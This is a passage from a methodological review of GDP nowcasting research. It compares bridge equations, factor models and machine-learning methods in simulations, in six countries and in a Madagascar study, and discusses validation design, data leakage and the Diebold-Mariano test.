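An ordinary regression cannot use 120 indicators with 28 quarters of data. The econometric models therefore used only indicators chosen by recursive feature elimination, an automatic search that repeatedly drops the least useful ones. The search could keep at most one indicator for every five quarters, or eight at 40 quarters and 40 at 200. Most of the machine-learning methods received 361 variables, made up of the three monthly values of all 120 indicators and the previous quarter's growth.

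The table gives the average RMSE relative to an AR(1). The last column is for the version with interactions.

| Model | 40 quarters | 80 | 100 | 200 | 40, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| Three-pass filter | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
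| Support vector, radial kernel | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The AR(1) is easy to beat here because past growth is a poor predictor of current growth. The factors keep only about half of their value from one month to the next, so about an eighth is left after a quarter. All the ratios therefore look better than they would if growth were more persistent, but this does not affect the ranking of the models.

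In the linear version, the three-pass filter was the most accurate model up to 100 quarters, and elastic net was the most accurate from 120. At 40 quarters the random forest beat the AR(1), which uses no indicators, while the bridge equation was 9% worse than the AR(1). The forest and the bridge equation were equally accurate at 80 quarters, and by 200 the bridge equation was far more accurate. In this economy, the nonlinear method did better than the bridge equation on short series, which is the reverse of the prediction. The study's conclusion about traditional models holds in the simulations only because the three-pass filter is one of them.

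A fault in the published tables makes the random forest's exact figures doubtful. They are identical to those of the support vector machine with a linear kernel in all three versions and at all seven series lengths from 60 quarters onwards. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to agree to two decimals 21 times, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The result at 40 quarters does not depend on these identical figures, because the two columns differ slightly there and the support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, had a relative RMSE of 0.90.

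These are also averages over 500 datasets, and a real country has only one. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn give a spread across datasets of 0.17 for the bridge equation and 0.09 for the forest at 40 quarters, so the bridge equation probably did better in a fair minority of them. (For the bridge equation, the spread jumps from 0.10 at 70 quarters to 0.32 at 80. A longer test period should narrow it, so the two groups of results may come from different runs.)

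### When the simulated economy is nonlinear

The three-pass filter came first at every length in both nonlinear versions, where Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn had expected nonlinear algorithms to do best. With interactions and 40 quarters, however, the indicators were nearly useless to every model. Even the filter was only 4% better than the AR(1), and elastic net was no better than the AR(1).

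The best nonlinear method in that version was the support vector machine with a radial kernel. Its relative RMSE was 0.03 lower than elastic net's at both 40 quarters (0.97 against 1.00) and 200 quarters (0.89 against 0.92). A forecaster who knew the economy was nonlinear would have gained very little by switching to a nonlinear method, even with 50 years of data.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn suggest the three-pass filter may approximate some of the nonlinearity. A simpler explanation is that the linear part of the relationship is easier to learn and the filter learns it well.

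The published equations do not fit the results, so it is hard to say how nonlinear the simulated economies were. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the squared terms account for about 1% of the variance of growth in the quadratic version. Yet adding them raised elastic net's relative RMSE at 200 quarters from 0.37 to 0.76. The simulation was presumably much more nonlinear than the printed coefficients imply.

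### Why the bridge equation did so badly at 40 quarters

Having to estimate coefficients for eight indicators from 28 training quarters makes a bridge equation only moderately less accurate. The estimation-error formula puts its expected RMSE 19% above the minimum. If the eight indicators explained just a third of the variance of growth, the equation would still have an RMSE of about 0.97 relative to the historical mean, which here is nearly the same as the AR(1). The three-pass filter's relative RMSE of 0.62 shows that the full set of indicators could explain much more than a third of the variance.

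The search for indicators probably caused most of the remaining loss of accuracy. Even if the 120 indicators were unrelated random numbers, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with 28 quarters of growth. The real correlations run from 0.2 to 0.6, so an automatic search over 28 quarters can easily choose an indicator that matches growth by chance over one that is useful for predicting it. The three-pass filter and elastic net avoid most of this problem because they can spread the weight over many indicators. MIDAS on principal components does too, and its relative RMSE at 40 quarters was 0.75, compared with 1.04 for MIDAS on the selected indicators.

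This also explains why the bridge equation gained so much from longer series. More quarters made the search more reliable and let it keep more indicators.

But few data-scarce countries have 120 indicators. There are 280,840 ways to choose three indicators from 120, but only 165 from Kenya's 11, so the bridge equation's main handicap in the simulation would be much smaller in Kenya. The forest and elastic net would also lose an advantage, because they would have far fewer noisy indicators to average. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn shortened the series but never reduced the number of indicators, so they simulated only one part of data scarcity. Their results apply better to countries such as China or Türkiye, which have dozens of indicators and moderately short series, than to Kenya or Mauritius.

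### Why the three-pass filter did so well

The simulated economies suit the three-pass filter unusually well because their 120 indicators follow two sets of factors, one that matters for the target and one that does not. Kelly and Pruitt (2011), in *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, designed the filter for predictors of this kind.

Kelly and Pruitt ran similar simulations. With 25 predictors, 70 observations, three relevant factors and three irrelevant ones, a single-factor filter achieved 82% of the R² (the share of variance explained) available to someone who knew the relevant factors. A regression on one principal component achieved 24%, because the component mixes relevant and irrelevant movements.

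The advantage was less consistent on real data. Kelly and Pruitt used 108 predictors for the United States from 1960 to 2009 to forecast 14 macroeconomic series, and measured how much each method explained beyond the series' own past. For consumption, the filter explained 32% of the remaining variance out of sample, against 10% for one principal component. For output, the filter explained 48%, against 45% for the principal component, and for GDP inflation it explained nothing.

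The dynamic factor model, by contrast, was less accurate than the bridge equation at every series length and in all three versions of the simulation, but it was one of the best models on real data from six countries. A model's rank in these simulations is therefore a poor guide to its rank in practice. The difference may arise because the artificial economy has eight independent factors, whereas many indicators in a real economy follow the same business cycle.

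### Six countries, 25 quarters

To test the models on real economies, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn chose six countries with very different data and nowcasted their GDP growth from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

| Country | Indicators | Complete data from | Quarters before the first nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | 2005Q3 | 50 |
| France | 77 | 2000Q2 | 71 |
| India | 15 | 2001Q2 | 67 |
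| Mauritius | 13 | 2014Q2 | 15 |
| Türkiye | 55 | 2005Q2 | 51 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 2011Q3 | 26 |

The researchers caused some of the shortage themselves by dropping every quarter in which any indicator was missing, so the indicator with the shortest history determined the start date. Türkiye's GDP growth series begins in 1987, but the sample begins in 2005, leaving 73 quarters of growth data unused. A bridge equation with three long-running indicators might have been able to use many of them.

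The number of indicators can also be misleading. Five of Mauritius's 13 are share-price indices and four are exchange rates. The others are consumer prices, foreign reserves, the central bank's policy rate and tourist arrivals, and only tourist arrivals directly measure activity. India has only two more indicators, but its 15 include industrial production, a business survey and several kinds of fuel consumption.

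The next table gives the RMSE over the full test period, converted to percentage points. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn report it in log growth to two decimals, so 0.02 is roughly two percentage points.

| Country | ARIMA benchmark | Bridge | Dynamic factor model | Three-pass filter | Elastic net | Lasso | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
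| France | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| India | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Türkiye | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Rounding to whole points is very coarse when the best models have errors of one or two points. Vietnam's bridge equation could have an RMSE anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and its error relative to ARIMA could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.6. (Its error in the pandemic quarters alone appears in another table as four points, which is impossible if both figures come from the same nowcasts.)

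Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn report that the bridge equation and the dynamic factor model each performed best in two countries, and linear machine learning in the other two. They name those last two as Türkiye and India in the introduction, but as Türkiye and Mauritius in the discussion of the results. Mauritius must be right, because in India the dynamic factor model had an error of two points and elastic net had an error of four.

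In the rounded figures, the dynamic factor model was the clear winner in China and India, and elastic net was in Türkiye, but the other three countries had no clear winner. The bridge equation tied for first with elastic net, to the nearest point, in France and Vietnam. Between those two methods, the bridge equation was ahead in India, elastic net was ahead in Türkiye, and they tied in the other four countries. These results do not support preferring either bridge equations or penalised regression over the other.

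The evidence against nonlinear methods is much stronger. The study includes eight of them: a single decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosting, support vector machines with radial and polynomial kernels, and two neural networks. The bridge equation had a lower rounded error than all eight in all six countries. Combining methods did not help either. Four averages of lasso with one or two nonlinear methods never had a lower rounded error than lasso by itself. (The study does not cover nearest-neighbour regression, although Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn describe their list as including every model ever used in nowcasting.)

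Traditional models were not always accurate. In Mauritius, where data were scarcest, the four versions of MIDAS had errors of 13, 14, 23 and 27 points, the worst in the comparison. Splitting indicators by month apparently left too many coefficients to estimate from the 15 quarters available at the start. A random forest would have been much safer than any of the four.

### Overfitting or record slumps?

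The random forest did worse relative to the bridge equation in India, which had 67 quarters of data before the first nowcast, than in Mauritius, which had 15. Its error was more than twice the bridge equation's in India and about one and a half times as large in Mauritius, and rounding doesn't change which gap is wider. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn attribute the poor results of nonlinear methods to overfitting in short series, but if that were the main reason, the forest should have come closest to the bridge equation where the series were longest.

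If the test period includes 2020, a random forest may do worse than a linear model even when the series are long, because a linear model can predict a slump deeper than any in its training data and a forest cannot.

The support vector machines allow a controlled comparison, because only the kernel changes. In India, the error was four points with a linear kernel and six with a radial one. It was three and four in France, and two and three in Türkiye. The kernels tied in the other countries. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn take the linear kernel's success in India as a sign that the country's economy is close to linear. The result could equally mean that the radial kernel's nowcasts returned towards the historical mean in quarters unlike any before, as they did in the worked example of a crash.

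A second test for Türkiye, which the researchers report in a footnote, favours the explanation based on slumps. In the calmer years from 2012 to 2017, the bridge equation came first, the random forest second and the dynamic factor model third. Elastic net, the winner in 2018–2024, was not in the top three. If the researchers used the same sample, the forest had only 27 quarters of data before its first nowcast. It still did relatively well in those years, which had no record slump, whereas it did badly in 2018–2024, with more data but a pandemic in the period.

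This also helps explain the disagreement with Bolhuis and Rayner, whose random forest had the lowest error of any single model for Türkiye in 2012–2019. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn attribute the difference to the indicators and the length of the sample, but their footnote suggests that the choice of test period mattered at least as much. The footnote covers one country and gives a ranking without the errors, so it can't settle the question.

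Overfitting may still be part of the problem. If so, a forest should become more useful to a central bank as the series grows, but another ten years of calm data will not fix errors caused by record slumps.

### Who chose the variables, and with which data

The bridge equation was worse than the AR(1) with 40 or 50 simulated quarters, but its error was about a third of ARIMA's in China, where it had 50 quarters to start from. The difference may lie partly in how the researchers chose its indicators. In the simulation they left the choice to an automatic search. For the six countries they used judgement in three ways:

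1. They looked for indicators with a high correlation with GDP growth.
2. They took the variables that lasso had selected as a starting point.
3. They added and removed variables to find the set with the lowest RMSE.

They do not say whether they used only training data for these steps. If the RMSE in the third step came from the test quarters, the bridge equation's results are too good, because a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which indicators would work best over the next six years.

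An invented example shows the rough size of this advantage. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 equally good equations on 25 test quarters. The errors are normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter, and the errors of any two equations have a correlation of 0.8. The lowest of the 20 RMSEs will typically be about 16% below the equations' true RMSE, or about 23% below with 200 equations. A few pandemic quarters with huge errors would widen this gap, because the RMSEs would then depend mostly on those quarters.

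An advantage of 16% could easily determine whether a bridge equation or elastic net has the lower error. It would not be enough to explain the random forest's poor results in India, France, Türkiye or Mauritius, where its error was at least 30% higher than the bridge equation's, even after allowing for rounding.

The machine-learning results also benefited from selection after the fact. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn ran each method on quarterly averages (or sums or end-of-quarter values) and again on indicators split by month, and reported the lower error. A forecaster would have had to choose between the two in advance. Under the assumptions of the invented example, picking the better of two versions cuts the RMSE by about 5%. So the machine-learning methods and the bridge equation both probably look better than they should, the bridge equation more so.

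Using lasso as a starting point for a bridge equation also makes the two approaches harder to compare, because the equation is then partly a machine-learning model. Lasso helps choose the variables, and least squares sets the coefficients. Barlas and colleagues got their most accurate final nowcast for Türkiye this way.

Judgement can also improve machine learning, as Cashin and colleagues found with lasso in China. By contrast, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn gave their models every indicator and relied on them to select the relevant ones. For China, that meant 90 indicators, or 270 variables after splitting by month, with only 50 quarters of data at the start. Few central banks would use a random forest this way without first removing the weakest indicators.

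Better selection might not make the forest competitive, however. In Barlas and colleagues' final nowcasts for Türkiye, choosing the indicators with lasso helped least squares far more than it helped the forest.

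## How the choice of benchmark and validation affects the result: the Madagascar study

Researchers have to choose the settings of a machine-learning model that fitting does not determine, such as the penalty in ridge regression, the number of neighbours or the depth of a tree. They have to do this with the same few dozen quarters of data that they need for training and testing. They also have to choose a benchmark. Either choice can determine which method appears to perform better.

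*Nowcasting Madagascar's real GDP using machine learning algorithms* (Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana, 2023) compares eight machine-learning methods with simple econometric models. The data cover 64 quarters and ten indicators, which is typical of a data-scarce country. A weighted average of the eight methods' nowcasts had an RMSE 55% lower than an autoregression's, but only 11% lower than that of a least-squares regression on the same ten indicators.

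### Choosing the number of neighbours

A forecaster usually tries several values of a setting and keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation quarters. In ordinary cross-validation, the forecaster randomly divides the quarters into groups called folds, trains the model on all the folds but one, and uses it to predict the one left out. The forecaster repeats this until each fold has been left out once.

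Forward chaining works like a pseudo-real-time test within the training period. The model predicts a few quarters at a time using only earlier quarters, so the validation quarters always follow the quarters used for training.

Cross-validation and forward chaining can favour different settings. For example, a forecaster might choose between two and three nearest neighbours using the eight invented quarters from the worked example of nonlinear methods, in which growth fell to 0% in quarter 5 and −4% in quarter 6. Cross-validation here leaves out one quarter at a time, and forward chaining starts by training on quarters 1 to 4. The table gives the squared errors.

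| Quarter | Cross-validation, 2 neighbours | Cross-validation, 3 neighbours | Forward chaining, 2 neighbours | Forward chaining, 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | | |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | | |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | | |
| 4 | 6.3 | 1.8 | | |
| 5 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| 6 | 36.0 | 40.1 | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 17.7 |

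Cross-validation selects three neighbours, while forward chaining selects two. Cross-validation selects three mainly because of quarter 5, whose third neighbour is quarter 6, the bottom of the slump. A forecaster nowcasting quarter 5 could not have used quarter 6, because it had not happened yet.

Cross-validation also makes the method look more accurate than it would have been. Over quarters 5 to 8, the lower of its two RMSEs is 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for forward chaining. But forward chaining has only four test quarters, and its choice depends almost entirely on quarter 6.

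### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

The case for ordinary cross-validation is that it wastes less data than forward chaining. In their first test, Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana had 48 training quarters, from 2007 to 2018, and used five steps of forward chaining with four validation quarters each, or 20 in total. If the last block ends where the training data end, the first model trains on 2007–2013 and predicts 2014, and the fifth trains on 2007–2017 and predicts 2018. Five-fold cross-validation would have used all 48 quarters for validation and trained each model on 38 or 39.

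If errors are independent and normally distributed, an RMSE measured over 20 quarters has a standard error of about 16%, compared with 10% over 48 quarters. Comparisons between two penalties are more precise because their errors tend to move together, but 20 quarters are still too few to distinguish penalties that perform similarly.

Forward chaining is also biased towards simple models, because its early steps have little training data. A least-squares regression on ten indicators has an expected RMSE 26% above its minimum when trained on the first step's 28 quarters, but 13% above it when trained on all 48, according to the estimation-error formula. A setting that does badly in the early steps might therefore work well for the final model.

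The forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir has made much of the case for cross-validation on time series. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. If such a model captures everything past growth can predict, filling a gap in the middle of the series is no easier than predicting the next quarter. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) recommend ordinary cross-validation for short series and forward chaining for the rest. They also advise testing the errors for leftover autocorrelation and dealing with any trends or breaks first.

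Most GDP nowcasts don't meet these conditions. Bridge equations and random forests use indicators, so they are not purely autoregressive. Year-on-year growth is also a problem, because the rates for neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarterly changes. Even if quarterly changes were independent, the year-on-year rates of neighbouring quarters would have a correlation of 0.75. A random split puts one quarter from many of these near-duplicate pairs in the training set and the other in the test set, and nearest-neighbour regression is especially likely to use the first to predict the second.

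There is also a problem with the autoregressive case itself. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, writes the expected cross-validated squared error as

σ² + estimation error − 2 × average of E(μ̂ₜεₜ),

where εₜ is the unpredictable part of growth in quarter t and μ̂ₜ is the prediction made from all the other quarters. Cross-validation ranks models correctly if the last term is zero. In an AR(1), however, this quarter's shock also affects growth in later quarters, and those are in the training data. The estimated coefficient therefore already reflects the shock, and the last term is generally not zero. The term is zero for the final quarter, which has no later quarters, and the bias disappears as the series grows. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not estimate its size, so it may be negligible with 60 quarters.

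Evidence from real data is mixed. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) used 62 real series to test how well each validation procedure estimated a model's later error. Procedures that kept the observations in order were the most accurate, although cross-validation worked well on artificial series whose behaviour did not change over time. Hewamalage and colleagues object that some of the models in that study could not handle trends, so they would have forecast poorly under any validation procedure.

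*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) found a different result for five monthly US series. For almost every series and horizon, choosing settings by five-fold cross-validation gave forecasts at least as accurate as choosing them on the last 25% of the training data. The settings chosen on recent data failed mostly in recessions. Forward chaining could have the same weakness in Madagascar, because the validation quarters for the first test would all come from 2014–2018 and the test period includes the pandemic.

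A compromise is to use folds of consecutive quarters and leave a gap on either side. For year-on-year growth, a gap of three quarters removes the overlap but excludes up to six quarters of training data per fold.

Ordinary cross-validation is reasonable for an autoregressive benchmark, and perhaps for growth over the previous quarter if the errors show no autocorrelation. Forward chaining is the safer default for year-on-year growth and for any series with a trend. Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana were right to use it because they predicted the level of GDP, which has a strong trend. However, one of the papers they cite in support, Bergmeir and Benítez's *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, is rather critical of testing only at the end of a series because this does not make full use of the data.

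### How test data get into a model

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data not used to develop a model. The lowest validation error among 20 penalties is too optimistic to report as a test error, and so is the lowest RMSE among 20 bridge equations.

Nested validation avoids this with two loops. The inner loop chooses the settings and the outer loop measures the error of the whole procedure, including the choice. Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as

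outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1).

Suppose a forecaster re-tunes a model before each of 16 test quarters, using five validation steps and 20 candidate settings. That takes 16 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,616 fits, which a computer can run quickly when each fit uses about 50 quarters of data. The number of quarters available, rather than computing time, limits nested validation in a data-scarce country.

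Leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable at prediction time gets into a model. This commonly happens when researchers rescale the data or choose indicators before splitting off the test period, or when they train on later data to predict earlier outcomes. In nowcasting, using an indicator before its release date also causes leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical model. All the papers in their review that claimed this had leakage. When the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

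Leakage affects simple models too, so it does not necessarily favour machine learning. But its effect can be larger than the differences that nowcasters care about. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), preparing a neural network's input sequences before splitting the data changed the RMSE by as much as 20.5% under ten-fold cross-validation. Simpler splits were affected much less.

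### Eight learners and three benchmarks

Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana used quarterly figures for electricity, petroleum, value-added tax, foreign investment, credit, two kinds of government spending, tourist arrivals, exports and imports. They adjusted the monetary series for inflation. Each model estimated a quarter's GDP from that quarter's indicators, without accounting for late releases.

Four of the eight learners were forms of linear regression: ridge, lasso, elastic net and principal component regression. The others were nearest neighbours, support vector regression with a linear kernel, a random forest and XGBoost. The benchmarks were an autoregression of year-on-year growth with four lags, or AR(4), and two least-squares regressions on the ten indicators, one in levels and one in logarithms.

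The Madagascar study trained the models on data to the end of 2018, 2020 or 2021 and tested them on the remaining quarters to the end of 2022. The table gives RMSEs in billions of ariary, the national currency.

| Model | Training, to 2018 | Test, 2019–2022 | Test, 2021–2022 | Test, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 129 | 179 | 141 | 90 |
| Weighted average of the eight learners | | 185 | 185 | 109 |
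| Elastic net | 131 | 197 | 201 | 158 |
| Ridge | 131 | 197 | 202 | 161 |
| Lasso | 127 | 202 | 210 | 200 |
| Least squares, levels | | 208 | 216 | 200 |
| Support vector regression | 131 | 264 | 227 | 211 |
| Random forest | 65 | 314 | 252 | 187 |
| Principal component regression | 133 | 331 | 216 | 163 |
| Nearest neighbours | 140 | 333 | 422 | 327 |
| AR(4) | | 410 | 356 | 290 |
| Least squares, logarithms | | 576 | 216 | 143 |

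An RMSE of 185 billion ariary is a large error for a nowcast. Quarterly GDP was only about 5,200 billion ariary, so the error is equivalent to roughly 3.5 percentage points of year-on-year growth. The errors sound smaller as percentages of GDP. In the first test, the weighted average was off by 2.8% on average.

A low training error did not mean a low test error. The random forest had by far the lowest RMSE in training, 65, but its RMSE in the first test was 314. Overfitting may be part of the reason, but a random forest also cannot predict GDP above its highest past level, which makes it a poor choice for a growing series. XGBoost's training error was close to elastic net's, which suggests that forward chaining had selected conservative settings for it.

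### What beating an autoregression shows

In the first test, replacing the AR(4) with the weighted average lowers the RMSE from 410 to 185. Replacing it with least squares in levels lowers the RMSE to 208, so ordinary regression achieves about 90% of the improvement.

The autoregression uses no indicators, so a model may beat it only because the model has indicators. To measure the value of the algorithm, the benchmark has to use the same indicators. A least-squares regression on quarterly indicators meets this requirement, and it is equivalent to a bridge equation once all the monthly data are in. Compared with least squares, XGBoost's RMSE is 14% lower, the weighted average's is 11% lower, ridge's and elastic net's are each 5% lower, and lasso's is 3% lower. The other four learners are less accurate than least squares.

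The AR(4) may also have been at a disadvantage because it lacked recent GDP data. Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana do not say whether it received actual GDP figures after 2018. If it did not, it was forecasting up to 16 quarters ahead, while the other models received new indicators every quarter. Barhoumi and colleagues' benchmarks for Nigeria and Botswana had the same problem.

Hewamalage and colleagues consider it essential to compare forecasts with the simplest benchmarks. For a seasonal series, that means using the value from a year earlier as the forecast, and for Madagascar's GDP it would make sense to add average growth to that value. If XGBoost had beaten this benchmark in 2019, an ordinary year, that would have been useful evidence that it works outside a crisis.

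Even the least-squares benchmark was easier to beat than it should have been, because it used all ten indicators with no penalty or selection, while the machine-learning models had their settings tuned on validation data. By the estimation-error formula, a regression on only three indicators would have an RMSE about 8% lower if the other seven added nothing, which is most of the weighted average's 11% lead. The other seven probably added something, so the real gain would be smaller. But central banks normally choose indicators for their bridge equations, and the study did not test one built that way.

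### Weights taken from the test quarters

A more serious problem with the 11% lead is that Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana calculated each learner's weight in the average from its mean squared error on the test set, then measured the average's accuracy on the same quarters. A forecaster in 2018 could not have known those weights.

The study does not give the formula for the weights in its average, but such weights are often inversely proportional to the squared errors. Under that rule, the errors in the first test would give XGBoost a weight of 21%, elastic net 17% and the random forest 7%. Training errors would instead favor the forest, giving it 37% and XGBoost 9%.

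Weights based on training errors would also have been a bad choice, because they reward overfitting. The study could instead have based the weights on errors in the 20 validation quarters, or used equal weights, which require no data. Either average might still have beaten least squares, since averaging often works well, as it did in Bolhuis and Rayner's study of Türkiye, but the published results include no such average.

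Despite its advantage, the average had a slightly higher RMSE than XGBoost in the first test, though it had the lowest mean absolute error. The paper's text also describes the average as the best model in the third test, but the table for that test gives it an RMSE of 109, against 90 for XGBoost.

### Why rescaling cannot help least squares

The least-squares regression in levels used "robust scaling", which subtracts each indicator's median and divides by the range between its first and third quartiles. Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana credit this scaling with the large improvement over the logarithmic regression, from 576 to 208. That explanation cannot be right. If mⱼ is the median of indicator xⱼ, sⱼ is its quartile range and zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ is the scaled indicator, then for any coefficients

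b₀ + Σbⱼxⱼ = (b₀ + Σbⱼmⱼ) + Σ(bⱼsⱼ)zⱼ.

Least squares gives the same predictions with the scaled indicators as with the original ones, because every equation in the original indicators has an equivalent in the scaled ones that makes identical predictions. Rescaling GDP as well would multiply all the errors by the same constant, so the predictions would still be the same once converted back.

The improvement must come from using levels instead of logarithms, and it seems to depend on only two quarters. According to the paper, the logarithmic model's largest misses were in the second and third quarters of 2020. If it missed by about 1,530 billion ariary (nearly 30% of GDP) in each of those quarters and was as accurate as the model in levels in the other 14, its RMSE would be 576 and its mean absolute error 338, almost exactly the published 576 and 339.

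Tourist arrivals are the most likely cause, because international travel nearly stopped in 2020. A 99% fall in arrivals is about ten times as large as a 10% fall when measured in levels, but 44 times as large in logarithms, so a coefficient estimated from ordinary quarters can produce an absurd prediction. This would also explain why the logarithmic model improved so much once 2020 was in the training data. It matched the levels model in the second test and had a 28% lower RMSE in the third.

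Scaling matters for penalised regression, support vector regression and nearest neighbours because it changes the size of the penalties or the distances between quarters. The paper describes scaling the dataset before splitting it. If the medians and quartiles used for scaling came from all 64 quarters, some information about the test period leaked into those models. The effect was probably small, and it could not have changed the results for least squares or for the tree ensembles, whose cut-offs move with the data.

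### The second and third tests

The weighted average has an RMSE of 184.614, a mean absolute error of 144.879 and a mean percentage error of 2.761 in both the first and second tests. The first test covers 16 quarters and the second only eight, with retrained models, so the row in the second table must have been copied from the first by mistake. The average's true accuracy in 2021–2022 is therefore unknown, and the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms the benchmarks is supported only by the other two tests.

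In the third test, least squares in logarithms had a lower RMSE than every individual learner except XGBoost. Its RMSE was 143, compared with 158 for elastic net, 161 for ridge and 327 for nearest neighbours. But the test covers only four quarters, and the same regression had the worst result of all in the first test, so the third test alone is weak evidence that most machine learning does worse than a traditional regression.

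XGBoost's results are the study's strongest evidence for machine learning. Its RMSE was the lowest in all three tests, at 14%, 35% and 37% below that of the better of the two least-squares models. Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana chose its settings by forward chaining, so the problem with the average's weights does not affect these results.

However, the three tests are not independent, because all of them include 2022 and two include 2021. XGBoost is also one of eight learners, and the paper does not report validation errors, so we cannot tell whether a forecaster would have picked it in advance. A forecaster who went by training errors would have picked the random forest. The RMSEs alone also cannot rule out that XGBoost's lead is partly due to chance.

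### A fairer test

A fair comparison for Madagascar would need no more data than Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana already had. It could go as follows:

1. Convert GDP and the indicators to year-on-year growth. Give every model the same ten indicators, limited to the figures available on the date of the nowcast.
2. Develop all the models on data from 2007 to 2018. Calculating growth uses up four quarters, which leaves 44. With five validation blocks of four quarters each, the first model has 24 quarters to train on.
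3. Choose the indicators for a bridge equation on the same validation blocks as the penalties, the number of neighbours and the tree depths.
4. Set any weights for combining models from the validation errors, or make them equal.
5. Nowcast 2019–2022 one quarter at a time, re-estimating every model, including the autoregression, after each GDP release.
6. Report the validation and test errors of every model, and do not change any settings after seeing the test errors.

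The third step matters most for the argument about machine learning. A bridge equation tuned this way would probably be small, because 24 training quarters are too few to estimate ten coefficients well. It would be harder to beat than either of the least-squares regressions in the study.

It would also help to compare models that differ in only one respect, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did for the United States. They changed one feature at a time in an autoregression and a factor model, such as how they chose the settings or whether the model was linear. Nonlinear methods improved the forecasts substantially, while the method of choosing settings made much less difference. They had monthly data going back to 1960, so the result is weak evidence for countries with 50 or 60 quarters of data, but the same design would work with Madagascar's data. For example, XGBoost could use only the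 indicators selected for the bridge equation, as Barlas and colleagues' models did for Türkiye.

Anyone who runs this test now already knows how 2019–2022 turned out and which method did best, so those quarters are no longer fully unseen data. GDP figures from 2023 onwards would be a cleaner test of Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana's published models, provided researchers keep the original settings.

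## Whether the measured gains could be chance: Armenia, Belarus and the pandemic quarters

In Madagascar, XGBoost's RMSE over 16 test quarters was 14% below that of a least-squares regression. XGBoost may be the better method, or it may have done better by chance in two or three quarters. An RMSE is an average, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Telling them apart requires the error in every quarter and a rule for how large a gap must be before chance becomes unlikely. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1994) proposed the rule that most economists use.

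### The Diebold-Mariano test

For each test quarter t, the forecaster subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's:

dₜ = (benchmark error)² − (model error)².

The difference is positive in quarters when the model was closer. If the two are equally accurate in the long run, the differences average zero, so the test measures how far their actual average is from zero:

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂.

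P is the number of test quarters, d̄ is the average difference and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences. When P is large and neither forecast is really better, DM falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time. Economists call a result outside that range significant at the 5% level.

These studies treat a nowcast as a forecast one quarter ahead, so σ̂ is the ordinary standard deviation. Forecasts h quarters ahead have overlapping errors, so the formula for σ̂² adds twice the covariances between differences up to h − 1 quarters apart.

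In the four invented quarters that illustrated relative RMSE, the model had a relative RMSE of 0.57, a 43% smaller error. The differences are −0.12, −0.12, 8.25 and 3.00, with an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 3.42, so DM = 2 × 2.75 / 3.42 = 1.61, which is not significant.

The 1.96 threshold is also too low for four quarters. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, made two changes for small samples. They multiply the statistic by

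√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P],

which is √[(P − 1)/P] when h = 1. They then compare it with Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. In the example, the statistic falls from 1.61 to 1.39 and the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.18.

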